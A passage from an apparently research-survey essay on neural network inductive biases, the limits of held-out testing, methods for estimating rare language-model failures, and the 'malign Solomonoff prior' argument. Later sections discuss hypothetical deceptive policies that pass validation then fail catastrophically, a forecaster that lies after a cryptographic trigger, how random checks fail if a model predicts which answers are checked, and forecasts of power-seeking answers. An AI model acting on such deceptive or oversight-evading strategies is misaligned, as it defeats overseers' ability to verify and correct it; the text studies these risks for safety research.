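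The researchers returned to functions of seven bits, trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested them on the other 64. Networks with small starting weights did well when the target function was simple. Networks with starting weights eight times larger did significantly worse on the same targets, even though they too had reached zero training error. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

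The networks with large weights were still biased towards simple functions, the simplest of which were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough because there are so many complex functions, about 2ᴷ of complexity K. If each has probability 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and the million or so functions of complexity 20 have the same total probability as the trillion of complexity 40. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total is 16 times as large at complexity 40 as at complexity 20, and 16 times larger again at complexity 60, so the learner keeps finding complicated functions that happen to fit.

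The prior can also be used to predict roughly how complex the trained functions will be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. Multiplying this by the prior gave a distribution over complexity that matched the main features of the one SGD produced. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights again meant worse generalisation, but those systems are too big for the full calculation, so the evidence there is only qualitative.

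Ridout, Nemenman and colleagues argue in *Bounds on learning with power-law priors* that a network able to fit anything needs a prior of almost exactly this shape. If probability falls off more slowly with rank than in the formula above, the learner fails on unseen data, and if it falls off faster, the learner can learn fewer functions. They report the same power law for many kinds of classifier. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis co-wrote all four of these studies, from the parameter-function map onwards, and they share many methods.

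### Networks that prefer complicated functions

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked at a wider range of architectures and found that simplicity bias is not inherent to neural networks. They drew random weights, computed each network's output over a grid of inputs, and measured the output's complexity by how rapidly it varied, what degree of polynomial it resembled, and how well it compressed. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with both.

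*Residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, push a network strongly towards simple functions. Multiplying internal signals together, as transformers' attention layers do, pushes it towards complex ones. Adding units to a layer does not affect the preference for simple or complex functions. Teney and colleagues also built a network out of sine waves that has no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it is useless in practice.

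These differences persist after training. One task was to predict whether the sum of several integers, modulo M, was at most M/2. A ReLU network learned this for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the label changes more often as the sum grows, it fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once the researchers had adjusted the scale of the signals.

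In another task, similar to the maze with red doors, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and both predicted the label during training. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, which is easier to use, while those with a somewhat weaker bias relied more on the digit. A preference for simple functions can therefore lead a network to learn the wrong function, and the error stays hidden as long as the digit and colour agree.

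These findings are consistent with the Oxford results, since both groups trace the bias to the architecture, but they change how those results should be interpreted. If ReLU units, residual connections and normalisation became popular because they worked, then engineers have been selecting a prior for decades without describing it that way, and a new architecture could have a different prior.

The preferences of transformers, on which language models are built, have been studied less thoroughly. Goldblum and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-2 favours repetitive strings. Teney and colleagues later generated a thousand sequences of 100 tokens from each of several untrained variants. Replacing the usual activation with ReLU made the sequences simpler, and tanh or sine made them more complex, much as in small networks. These results describe models before training, and Mingard and colleagues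 concede that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond those present at the start.

### Volume, path and flatness

Researchers have long disputed where the bias comes from. The experiments above support an explanation based on *volume*, meaning the share of parameter space that computes a given function. Chiang and colleagues, whose work Teney and colleagues discuss, provide further support. They found that training without gradients can produce networks that generalise as often as those trained by gradient descent. Teney and colleagues could reproduce such results with a different loss function but not with their sine-wave network, so the bias seems to come from the architecture. They also started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, and it did not lead to a complex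 solution.

Other researchers emphasise the *path* that training takes. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that in linear models with more weights than examples, the path alone can determine which solution training finds. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 with the answer 2. Any weights that add up to 2 will fit, including 2 and 0. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts and stops at w₁ = w₂ = 1, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Randomly drawn weights that fit the example would instead be scattered along the whole line of solutions.

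Under some conditions, the path SGD takes and the volume around minima favour the same solutions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD with a random process whose long-run distribution is the Bayesian posterior. If the noise in SGD's gradients were equally strong in all directions and never changed, SGD would behave like this process, at a "temperature" set by the amount of noise. It would then favour minima with large Bayesian evidence, which rewards both good fit and a large surrounding volume. This is an idealisation, because gradient noise in real networks varies across parameter space. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which moves to an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the points it visits there approximates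 the posterior near that optimum, but this does not determine which optimum training reaches.

A third explanation is based on *flat minima*, parameter settings around which the loss rises slowly. Many studies have found that networks in flatter minima generalise better. In one study, described by Valle Pérez and colleagues, Wu and colleagues used misleading extra data to vary a network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100 percent, and the error closely followed a measure of flatness.

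But one can change the flatness without changing the function, as Dinh and colleagues pointed out. For example, a model that computes abx, with loss (ab − 1)², makes the same predictions at a = b = 1 as at a = 100, b = 0.01. But the curvature of the loss in the direction of b is 2a², which is 2 in the first case and 20,000 in the second. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that even with a better definition of flatness, we would still have to explain why some solutions are so much flatter than others, and they think the parameter-function map can do this.

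Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* replaces curvature with a quantity that smooth rescaling leaves unchanged. This quantity, the *learning coefficient* λ, measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the permitted excess loss ε decreases. The volume scales roughly as ε^λ. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so one can think of 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

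Suppose a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and the loss must be below 0.0001. If the loss is a² + b², both parameters must be close to zero, and the permitted region has an area of about 0.00008. If the loss is a²b², only one of them needs to be small, and the area is about 0.056, roughly 700 times larger. Both models have two parameters, but λ is 1 for the first and 1/2 for the second, so the second has only one effective parameter.

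Among regions that fit n examples equally well, a region's posterior weight is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), so the advantage of a smaller λ grows with the amount of data. This is a theorem about Bayesian learners. Applying it to SGD takes a further argument, and the research programme Hoogland described in 2025 aims to make that connection.

The case for volume is strongest on small tasks, where volume predicts which functions SGD will find and roughly how often. These results do not show that volume is decisive for large language models. A comparison like the one with handwritten digits takes at least thousands of complete training runs, which nobody can afford for a model of that size.

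### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) thinks much of the mystery was unnecessary. He distinguishes *restriction biases*, which exclude some functions, from *soft inductive biases*, which only disfavour them. A learner with a soft bias can represent noise and still choose a simple function when one fits. This distinction makes Zhang's experiment look less strange. Wilson reproduced its main features with a Gaussian process, which fitted noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalised reasonably well.

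Soft biases can also work better than rigid ones. Wilson describes networks that were biased towards rotational symmetry but not constrained to it. They matched networks with the symmetry built in at predicting the properties of molecules, where the symmetry is exact, and did significantly better on data where it held only approximately.

He supports this view with an old theorem. Give each function h in a countable class a weight P(h) before seeing any data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent examples, every h satisfies

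error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

This bound resembles the earlier one for a finite class, but the penalty depends on the weight of the chosen function instead of the number of functions available. If the weights halve with each extra bit of description, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and has trained on a million examples has a penalty of about 6 percentage points, however many parameters it has. Researchers have used refined versions of the bound to get meaningful guarantees for networks with billions of parameters.

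Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn doubt that simplicity explains the success of these networks. They argue that in the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a *class* of functions with generalisation. The newer accounts call an individual function simple because it has small weights or a short description, and no theorem connects those properties with generalisation. They think that calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a familiar rule of method.

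Wilson's bound holds for any weights fixed in advance, so it doesn't refute Sterkenburg and colleagues. If someone gave a weight of one half to a huge, patternless table of answers, the bound would penalise that table less than the simplest rule. The table would almost certainly fit the training data badly, but so do most simple rules. When a simple function both fits and generalises, the bound explains why its training and test errors are close. It doesn't explain why the world contains data that simple functions fit, or why SGD finds such functions. Experiments like Mingard's address why SGD finds them, but Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the existence of such data remains an assumption.

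### Simple in which language?

Simplicity also depends on how one describes a function, for neural networks as much as for Solomonoff's prior. A programmer can write Teney's modular sum in one line of code for any value of M, but ReLU networks learned only the version that varies most slowly. A short program can also generate a long string of pseudorandom digits that ordinary compression methods cannot shorten. Measurements of simplicity bias rely on proxies such as compressibility and rate of variation, which only sometimes agree with program length. One therefore cannot infer that a network will favour a strategy just because it is easy to state in English or to program.

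The network's prior nonetheless resembles Solomonoff's closely enough that Mingard and colleagues suggest looking for links between the two. Both priors give a function the probability that a randomly configured machine will produce it. But Solomonoff's machine can run any program for any length of time, whereas a feedforward network of fixed size performs a fixed amount of computation for each answer. A hypothesis that is short to write down but slow to run could therefore have considerable weight under Solomonoff's prior and none in such a network.

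Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the experiments also identify a function only by its outputs, in this case on 128 bit strings or 100 images. P(f) combines the volume of all parameter settings that give the same outputs, so it cannot show how much of that volume belongs to networks that pursue a goal. A network also has little need to represent a goal in tasks such as telling even digits from odd ones. Arguments that deceptive models are simple or numerous require a measure that distinguishes networks by how they compute their answers.

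## What does good performance on held-out data guarantee?

A developer can test a trained network without knowing anything about its prior. Testing gives the same guarantee for a lookup table, a straight line and a network with a trillion parameters, as long as the test examples come from the distribution the model will be used on.

Let p be the model's true error rate, the probability that it gives a wrong answer to a fresh question from that distribution. The developer draws n held-out questions, and the model gets a fraction p̂ of them wrong. She wants to know how far p might exceed p̂. For any margin t and any positive number λ,

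P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ E[e^(λn(p − p̂))] / e^(λnt),

because a positive quantity with average A reaches the value V with probability at most A/V. The questions are independent, so the average on the right splits into n factors, one for each question. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) if the error on a question always lies between 0 and 1. The best choice of λ is 4t, which gives *Hoeffding's bound*:

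P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.012. If a model gets 2 percent of the test questions wrong, its true error rate is below about 3.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Unlike the bounds in earlier sections, this one has no term for the number of functions available or the weight of the chosen one. The developer fixed the model before drawing the test questions, so training could not fit the model to them. If she tests 1,000 models on the same questions and keeps the best, she has to replace ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ), and the margin grows from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

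### When no test fails

Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary when the model makes no mistakes in testing. A model with failure rate p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is 3/n or more, that probability is at most e⁻³, or about 5 percent. So after n clean tests the developer can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 tests this is 0.0003, about forty times tighter than Hoeffding's margin. A failure rate of 0.0003 would still produce about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

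Safety evaluations often find no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against scheming. They stress that zero failures give only an upper limit on the failure rate. By the 3/n rule, the limit for that study is a little over 1 in 1,000.

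The 95 percent is a property of the testing procedure. A model with a failure rate above 0.0003 would pass all 10,000 tests less than 5 percent of the time. Once a particular model has passed, the probability that its failure rate is above 0.0003 also depends on how likely training was to produce a model with a failure rate that high.

### Cheap errors and catastrophic ones

Held-out testing gives an *average-case guarantee*, a bound on how often or by how much the model errs over the whole distribution. Without further assumptions about the model, no finite sample can give a *worst-case guarantee*, which would hold on every input, however rare.

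Often it is enough to keep the average error low and correct the system as it runs, because no small number of errors does much harm. Such settings are called *low-stakes*. For example, if a translation system mistranslates 300,000 sentences out of a billion and each mistake costs someone ten cents, the total cost is 30,000 dollars, and the developer can collect complaints and retrain the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying the estimated failure rate by the expected number of queries, and notes that models with comparable benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in the number of failures this predicts.

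The calculation is less comforting if a single failure is a disaster. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a system may receive many more inputs in use than in training, so training cannot be relied on to make a behaviour rare enough if it must never happen. Testing has the same limitation. A developer needs about three billion tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a billion uses will produce no more than one failure on average.

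Including the severity of errors in the loss, so that a low average loss would rule out disasters, also widens Hoeffding's margin, which is proportional to the largest possible loss. If an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and a catastrophe has a loss of a million, the margin for 10,000 tests grows from 0.012 to about 12,000, which is far too large to be useful.

### A bad policy that passes

Kokotajlo's hypothetical policy, which gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N), falls squarely into this gap. Over N questions in training and 10N in use, with N large,

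chance of a clean record in training = (1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90,

chance of at least one catastrophe in use = 1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63.

A good policy, which never gives a catastrophic answer, has a clean record with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, a clean record multiplies the odds of the bad policy against the good one by 0.90. Odds of 1 to 1,000 before training become 0.9 to 1,000 afterwards, and odds of 1,000 to 1 become 900 to 1, which still strongly favours the bad policy.

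More tests do help, but the number required is large:

| Clean answers observed | Factor by which the bad policy's odds change |
|---|---|
| N | 0.90 |
| 10N (as many as in use) | 0.37 |
| 30N | 0.05 |
| 100N | 0.00005 |

The same arithmetic applies to a deterministic policy that always fails on some rare kind of question, if the questions are i.i.d. and that kind makes up 1/(10N) of them.

Shah objects to Hubinger that a model with a bad prior would do badly in validation, so nobody would deploy it. He is right when the failure rate is high. A model that fails on one in 1,000 questions has only about a 0.005 percent chance of passing all 10,000 questions in a test.

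But with 10,000 tests and a billion expected uses, a policy with any failure rate between about one in a billion and 3 in 10,000 is likely to fail at least once in use and still has at least a 5 percent chance of passing every test. Across most of that range, which covers more than five orders of magnitude, the good and bad policies will nearly always have identical validation scores, so only the prior can favour one over the other. Shah's objection therefore doesn't rule out a malign prior. He seems to have accepted something close to this, since he wrote in the same discussion that even perfectly i.i.d. data would not necessarily solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a learned optimiser to have the intended objective.

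None of this makes the bad policy likely. Rare errors are usually harmless. A model that is wrong once in a million questions will mostly make unimportant errors that don't combine into a larger problem. Kokotajlo's policy is dangerous because all its rare failures are catastrophic, and we would need some reason to expect a learner to find such a policy.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Language models are usually judged by their average loss on held-out text, but models with similar loss can behave very differently. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model openings that break the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of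 each letter.

They did in 43.7 percent of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with none before training. Reizinger and colleagues also trained two other versions with extra data that encouraged the matching rule in one and discouraged it in the other. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the rule on the odd openings. The test loss does not depend on those openings, so the researchers attribute the 43.7 percent to inductive bias.

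The odd openings have zero probability under the training distribution, so this is a case of distribution shift. Reizinger and colleagues also prove a result about prompts that do occur, but very rarely. It concerns *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They start with an idealised model that has this ability and construct a second model that differs from it only after a few long prompts, where it swaps the two most likely continuations. The second model gives the wrong answer after those prompts, but long prompts are so improbable that the difference in average loss can be as small as one likes.

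Suppose a prompt occurs once in a billion times, and that after it the second model swaps the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its expected loss rises by only about 0.0000000018, measured in natural logarithms. No practical test set would detect that difference, although unlimited data would distinguish the two models. The proof shows only that such pairs of models exist. It does not show whether training would ever find the worse model.

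### Checking answers at random during use

Hubinger proposed relying less on i.i.d. data and more on what he called *verifiability*. People would need some way to check the model's answers, and they would check a random sample of them while the model is in use. He argued that a deceptive model has much more freedom if it knows people will simply trust its answers than if it knows they will check some at random.

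Shah asked how this differed from evaluating the model on a validation set. He imagined a model trained to forecast daily COVID cases that uses a sensible formula until somebody factors RSA-2048. It then reports a billion cases, everyone stays at home, and the model takes over the world. Hubinger replied that random checks ensure that the guarantee holds, whereas ordinary validation relies on an assumption about the data. Shah answered that random checking just splits the deployment data into a validation set and a remainder, so the usual theorem for i.i.d. samples applies, whatever data the model trained on.

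Shah and Hubinger eventually agreed about most of this. Shah suggested that a match between training and validation data matters for capabilities, because it makes the validation score high, and that a match between validation and deployment data matters for safety. Hubinger accepted this, and Hoeffding's bound supports it. The bound holds whatever data the model trained on, as long as the test questions come from the distribution of questions in use.

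I.i.d. checks during use therefore add no new kind of guarantee, as Shah argued, but they make the existing guarantee apply to the inputs the model receives in use, which helps if the world has changed since the developer collected her validation set. Suppose people check 1 percent of the forecaster's answers. The checks find nothing wrong until someone factors RSA-2048. After that, every answer is false, and the checks have a 95 percent chance of catching one within 300 answers. If the model needs only one false answer to do its damage, that answer has a 99 percent chance of going unchecked, and a check helps only if it comes before people act on the answer. Hubinger acknowledged that verifiability still gives only average-case guarantees. He and Shah also agreed that the checks fail if the model can predict which answers people will check, although Hubinger did not expect true randomness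 to be hard to get.

Hubinger hoped to relax the requirement further by having people judge whether the model's justification convinces them, perhaps after two models have debated the matter, instead of comparing its answer with an independently known truth. Shah was surprised that Hubinger would assume that whatever convinces a person is true. Hubinger shared the concern, but replied that debate and similar proposals already rely on assumptions like this. People could use such checks even on questions to which nobody knows the answer. But Hoeffding's bound would then limit only the errors that the checker can recognise, and a deceptive model would presumably try to make errors that the checker can't recognise.

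### Making rare failures common

If neither validation nor random checking can find failures rarer than about one in n, a developer has to learn more from each test. One way is to search for inputs that cause failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such searches show where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail. *Importance sampling* estimates this probability by making failures more common in the sample and then correcting for the change.

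Suppose a model gives a harmful answer one time in a million. The developer samples from an altered version that gives harmful answers one time in ten, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If that ratio is always 1 in 100,000, the weighted average over all samples is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, and a few hundred samples give a decent estimate.

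*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models trained to refuse harmful requests. The study first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions from each of five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word, but when sampled 10,000 times per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer more efficiently, the study added a vector to each model's internal activations that made such answers more likely. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

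Reichherzer and colleagues alter the model differently. They reverse the change that safety fine-tuning made to its output probabilities, and continue past the original model until failures are common. There they measure the failure rate and how fast its logarithm changes, then extrapolate along a straight line to the fine-tuned model. One test concerns code that compares two secret tokens, where a careless comparison can leak information through its running time. Two thousand direct samples typically contain no failures, and measuring the rates before and after fine-tuning takes a few hundred thousand. With about 1,000 labelled samples per batch, 37 of the 41 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

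However, the altered model has to fail in the same way as the original. On one programming task, none of the original model's failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures, and importance sampling's estimate was about 1 percent of the true rate. The straight-line extrapolation did much better on that task but was badly wrong on some others. Neither method seems well suited to a policy that fails under a condition nobody has thought of. A developer would not know which behaviour to amplify, and if fine-tuning never suppressed the behaviour, reversing the fine-tuning might not reveal it.

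### Forecasting from near misses

A model's near misses contain information about failures that have not happened yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model responds with a specified bad behaviour. They convert this into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the fraction that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to forecast the highest score in a much larger set.

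They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72 percent of the time and too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low in 72 percent of cases.

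Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of a large number of system prompts. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the evaluation set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

The method's usefulness for a policy like Kokotajlo's depends on how the policy produces its rare failures. If it randomises through its output probabilities, every question has an elicitation probability of 1/(10N), and a developer who knows which answer to look for could detect the danger from a single question. If it instead always fails on one rare kind of question and never on any other, the developer would get no such warning from the other questions.

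*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this weakness. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecast from common prompts alone can succeed. The problem also occurs with natural data. On toxic prompts from real users, Jones's method underestimated the highest probability of an offensive first word for all eleven models tested, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

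Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the forecast from a small set of inputs matches the worst results on a larger one, while blocking any change that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must not reveal a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simple world of mazes and traps. But the fine-tuning needs examples of the rare failures, or at least inputs with similar scores, so it cannot be relied on to help with a kind of failure that never appears in the training data.

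### Estimates from inside the network

Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, wanted a way to estimate the probability of a failure even when nobody can find an input that causes it. To get known answers to test against, they ran transformers of one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds and recorded how often each word or word fragment was the model's top choice. They then selected outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and tested how well various methods could estimate those probabilities from only 65,536 runs of the model.

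Two of the methods use gradients to guide importance sampling over inputs. Another, *quadratic logit decomposition*, uses the network's final internal activations on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't have to search for a failing input. It splits each activation into a component along a direction relevant to the rare output and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability of the rare output is the fraction of artificial activations that would produce it.

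Importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, partly because many estimates were exactly zero. That adjustment is impossible for a real system whose failure rate is unknown. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test without the adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest outputs, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities because the two parts of an activation are not independent.

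Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A probability of one in a hundred million, for example, is the product of eight probabilities of one in ten. At each step the method discards the activations furthest from producing the rare output, copies the others, and perturbs the copies. Its estimates were less biased than those of quadratic logit decomposition, but the older method scored better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates, as one would probably want for catastrophic failures.

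Wu and Hilton illustrate the appeal of working from activations with the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling fails, but one can easily estimate the probability by treating the hash as random. A deceptive model that waits for a cryptographic signal would pose a similar difficulty. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output under it. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no model could satisfy it by accident. So far, Wu and Hilton, like Parulekar and Liu, have estimated only the probability of a single output token, on artificial inputs whose tokens are independent. Real catastrophes would more likely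 involve long sequences of outputs or actions.

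## How could a prior favour a predictor with its own goals?

Held-out tests cannot rule out a policy whose rare failures are all catastrophic, so it matters whether a learner's prior would favour one. Paul Christiano gave the best-known reason to think it might in a 2016 blog post. He argued that Solomonoff's prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, would let intelligent agents with their own aims control many important predictions. In 2020 he extended the argument to neural networks.

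### Two ways to contain the truth

Christiano calls a prior P *universal* if, for every computable prior Q, there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) > c Q(x) for every string x. Solomonoff's prior provably has this property. If c is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then Q never gives the data more than 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability that P gives them. As with the choice of machine, this factor matters only while data are limited.

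If a sensible person's beliefs about the world amount to a computable predictor, a universal prior contains them *directly*, as a program that computes the predictor. It also contains them *indirectly*, through programs that work as priors themselves by going through many hypotheses, weighting them in their own way, and predicting accordingly. Christiano admits that there is no sharp line between the two.

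*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) illustrates the indirect route with an imaginary programming language called python^10, a clumsy version of Python. In python^10, a letter or digit counts only if the programmer types it ten times in a row, except inside quoted text. The instruction to print "Hello, world!" therefore starts with ten p's and ten r's, and takes 67 characters. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program. Typing exec in python^10 takes 40 characters, and the ordinary Python instruction can follow in quotation marks, for a total of 66.

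Using exec shortens longer programs much more. If a program has 1,000 letters and digits outside quotation marks, they take 10,000 characters when written directly and 1,044 through exec. Nearly all the shortest programs in python^10 therefore run through ordinary Python. If python^10 had some security feature that Python lacks, these programs would bypass it. Even without exec, the shortest way to write a complicated program would be to write an interpreter for a better language and then write the program in that language.

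An agent can play the same part as the interpreter. Christiano thinks "draw a random program" is a poor prior, and that an intelligent agent could find a better one just by thinking. For instance, the agent could consider only hypotheses that explain why it exists and under which its decisions matter. This rules out the overwhelming majority of programs, so the agent can give more weight to the real world.

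Let d be the number of bits in the direct program, and a the number needed to specify the agent. Suppose the agent's own prior gives the truth a weight of 2⁻ᵇ. The indirect route then has a weight of about 2^(−(a + b)), compared with 2⁻ᵈ for the direct one, so the indirect route has more weight if a + b < d. With d = 1,000, a = 100 and b = 600, it has about 2³⁰⁰ times as much weight as the direct one. Nobody has calculated these three numbers for a realistic case, and most of the dispute is about how large they are.

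The agent might be an honest forecaster, but many other goals would also give it a reason to predict well for a while, because people rely on accurate predictors and that gives the agent influence. Some of these goals may take fewer bits to specify than honest forecasting does. The shortest good predictor could then be an agent with an unrelated goal. Christiano worries that it would do something catastrophic once accurate predictions no longer served that goal, for example when nobody could check them any more.

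### A civilisation inside a program

In 2016, Christiano described where a predictor with its own goals might come from. In his argument, a learner with unlimited computing power applies Solomonoff's prior to the bits from a camera, and people make important decisions based on its forecasts. The direct hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and outputs the camera's bits. The laws of physics may take few bits to describe, but the program must also locate the Earth and the camera and specify how the camera encodes its signal, which takes many more bits.

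A program might simulate some other simple universe for a very long time. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so it does not penalise the long simulation. Life might evolve in that universe and spread, and scientists there might discover that their physics is simple. This would mean that a short program computes their world and that their actions affect Solomonoff's prior. Some of them might look for worlds where people use this prior to make important decisions, work out what data those people would see, and write those data where a simple program might read them. A program that simulated their universe and read those data would predict the camera's bits accurately until the scientists wrote something false at a decisive moment to change what people do.

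Short programs can generate complex worlds. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and these rules are enough to carry out any computation. But it is speculation that intelligent life would evolve in such a world and want to influence forecasts made outside it.

Xu tries to estimate how long the program would be. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. He uses the smallest figure because the civilisation can concentrate on learners whose machine describes the civilisation's world briefly. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, though he has no example, and 2 bytes for a rule like "read this cell every so many steps". The total is 16 bytes, and he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

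He compares this with the information in the learner's observations. By the time anyone uses the prior for an important decision, the data will show that they are using it, that the decision matters, and which machine defines program length. Xu guesses that this information amounts to at least a million bytes. He concludes that any program that fits the data must be at least that long, and that describing a universe with agents takes up only a tiny part of that length. He admits that he may have the reasoning backwards. A short program can also print a very long string, so a million bytes of observations may not require a million-byte program.

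Xu's remaining guesses concern how much the civilisation gains by being selective. Perhaps between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that gives the civilisation a large weight. If it ignores all other universes, it can devote a million to a billion times as much of its predictive weight to these. If only one decision in 1,000 is important enough to influence, it gains another factor of 1,000. This advantage is known as the *anthropic update*.

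Together the gains come to a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which is worth only 30 to 40 bits of program length. That is about 4 to 5 bytes, too few to offset the length of even a 16-byte universe. But the direct hypothesis also has to specify a universe. If the two universes take about the same number of bits, the outcome depends on whether it takes more bits to locate the camera or the place where the civilisation writes. Xu's figures aren't enough to tell which. He says his argument is closer to an existence claim, because he needs only one simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence ours. That universe only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

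### Does betrayal make a program longer?

Adding a malign instruction to an honest predictor makes the program longer, so Solomonoff's prior gives it less weight. Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits long, and someone adds a 30-bit instruction to reverse every forecast after the ten-millionth. The new program has about a billionth of the old one's weight.

The civilisation's betrayal adds nothing to the length of its program, because no instruction specifies it. Similarly, a chess program can sacrifice its queen on move 31 without an instruction to do so, because its procedure for choosing moves leads to that sacrifice in some games. The program in Christiano's story contains the laws of a universe, its initial state and a rule for reading bits from it. The inhabitants of that universe predict well and later lie because they have worked out that this serves their goals.

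This rebuts the objection, but it doesn't show that the program with agents is as short as the best honest program. Michael Cohen proposed an honest competitor in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). It would make the anthropic update mechanically, by drawing programs from the same prior and keeping those that resemble the worlds of people who use that prior to make decisions. It would then predict as well as the civilisation does, but contain no agents that could betray the user. Christiano had already argued that describing the prior inside itself usually takes much more code than describing a simple universe. Cohen replied that the civilisation's program has the same kind of overhead. Neither has calculated the size of this overhead.

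### Where would the civilisation write?

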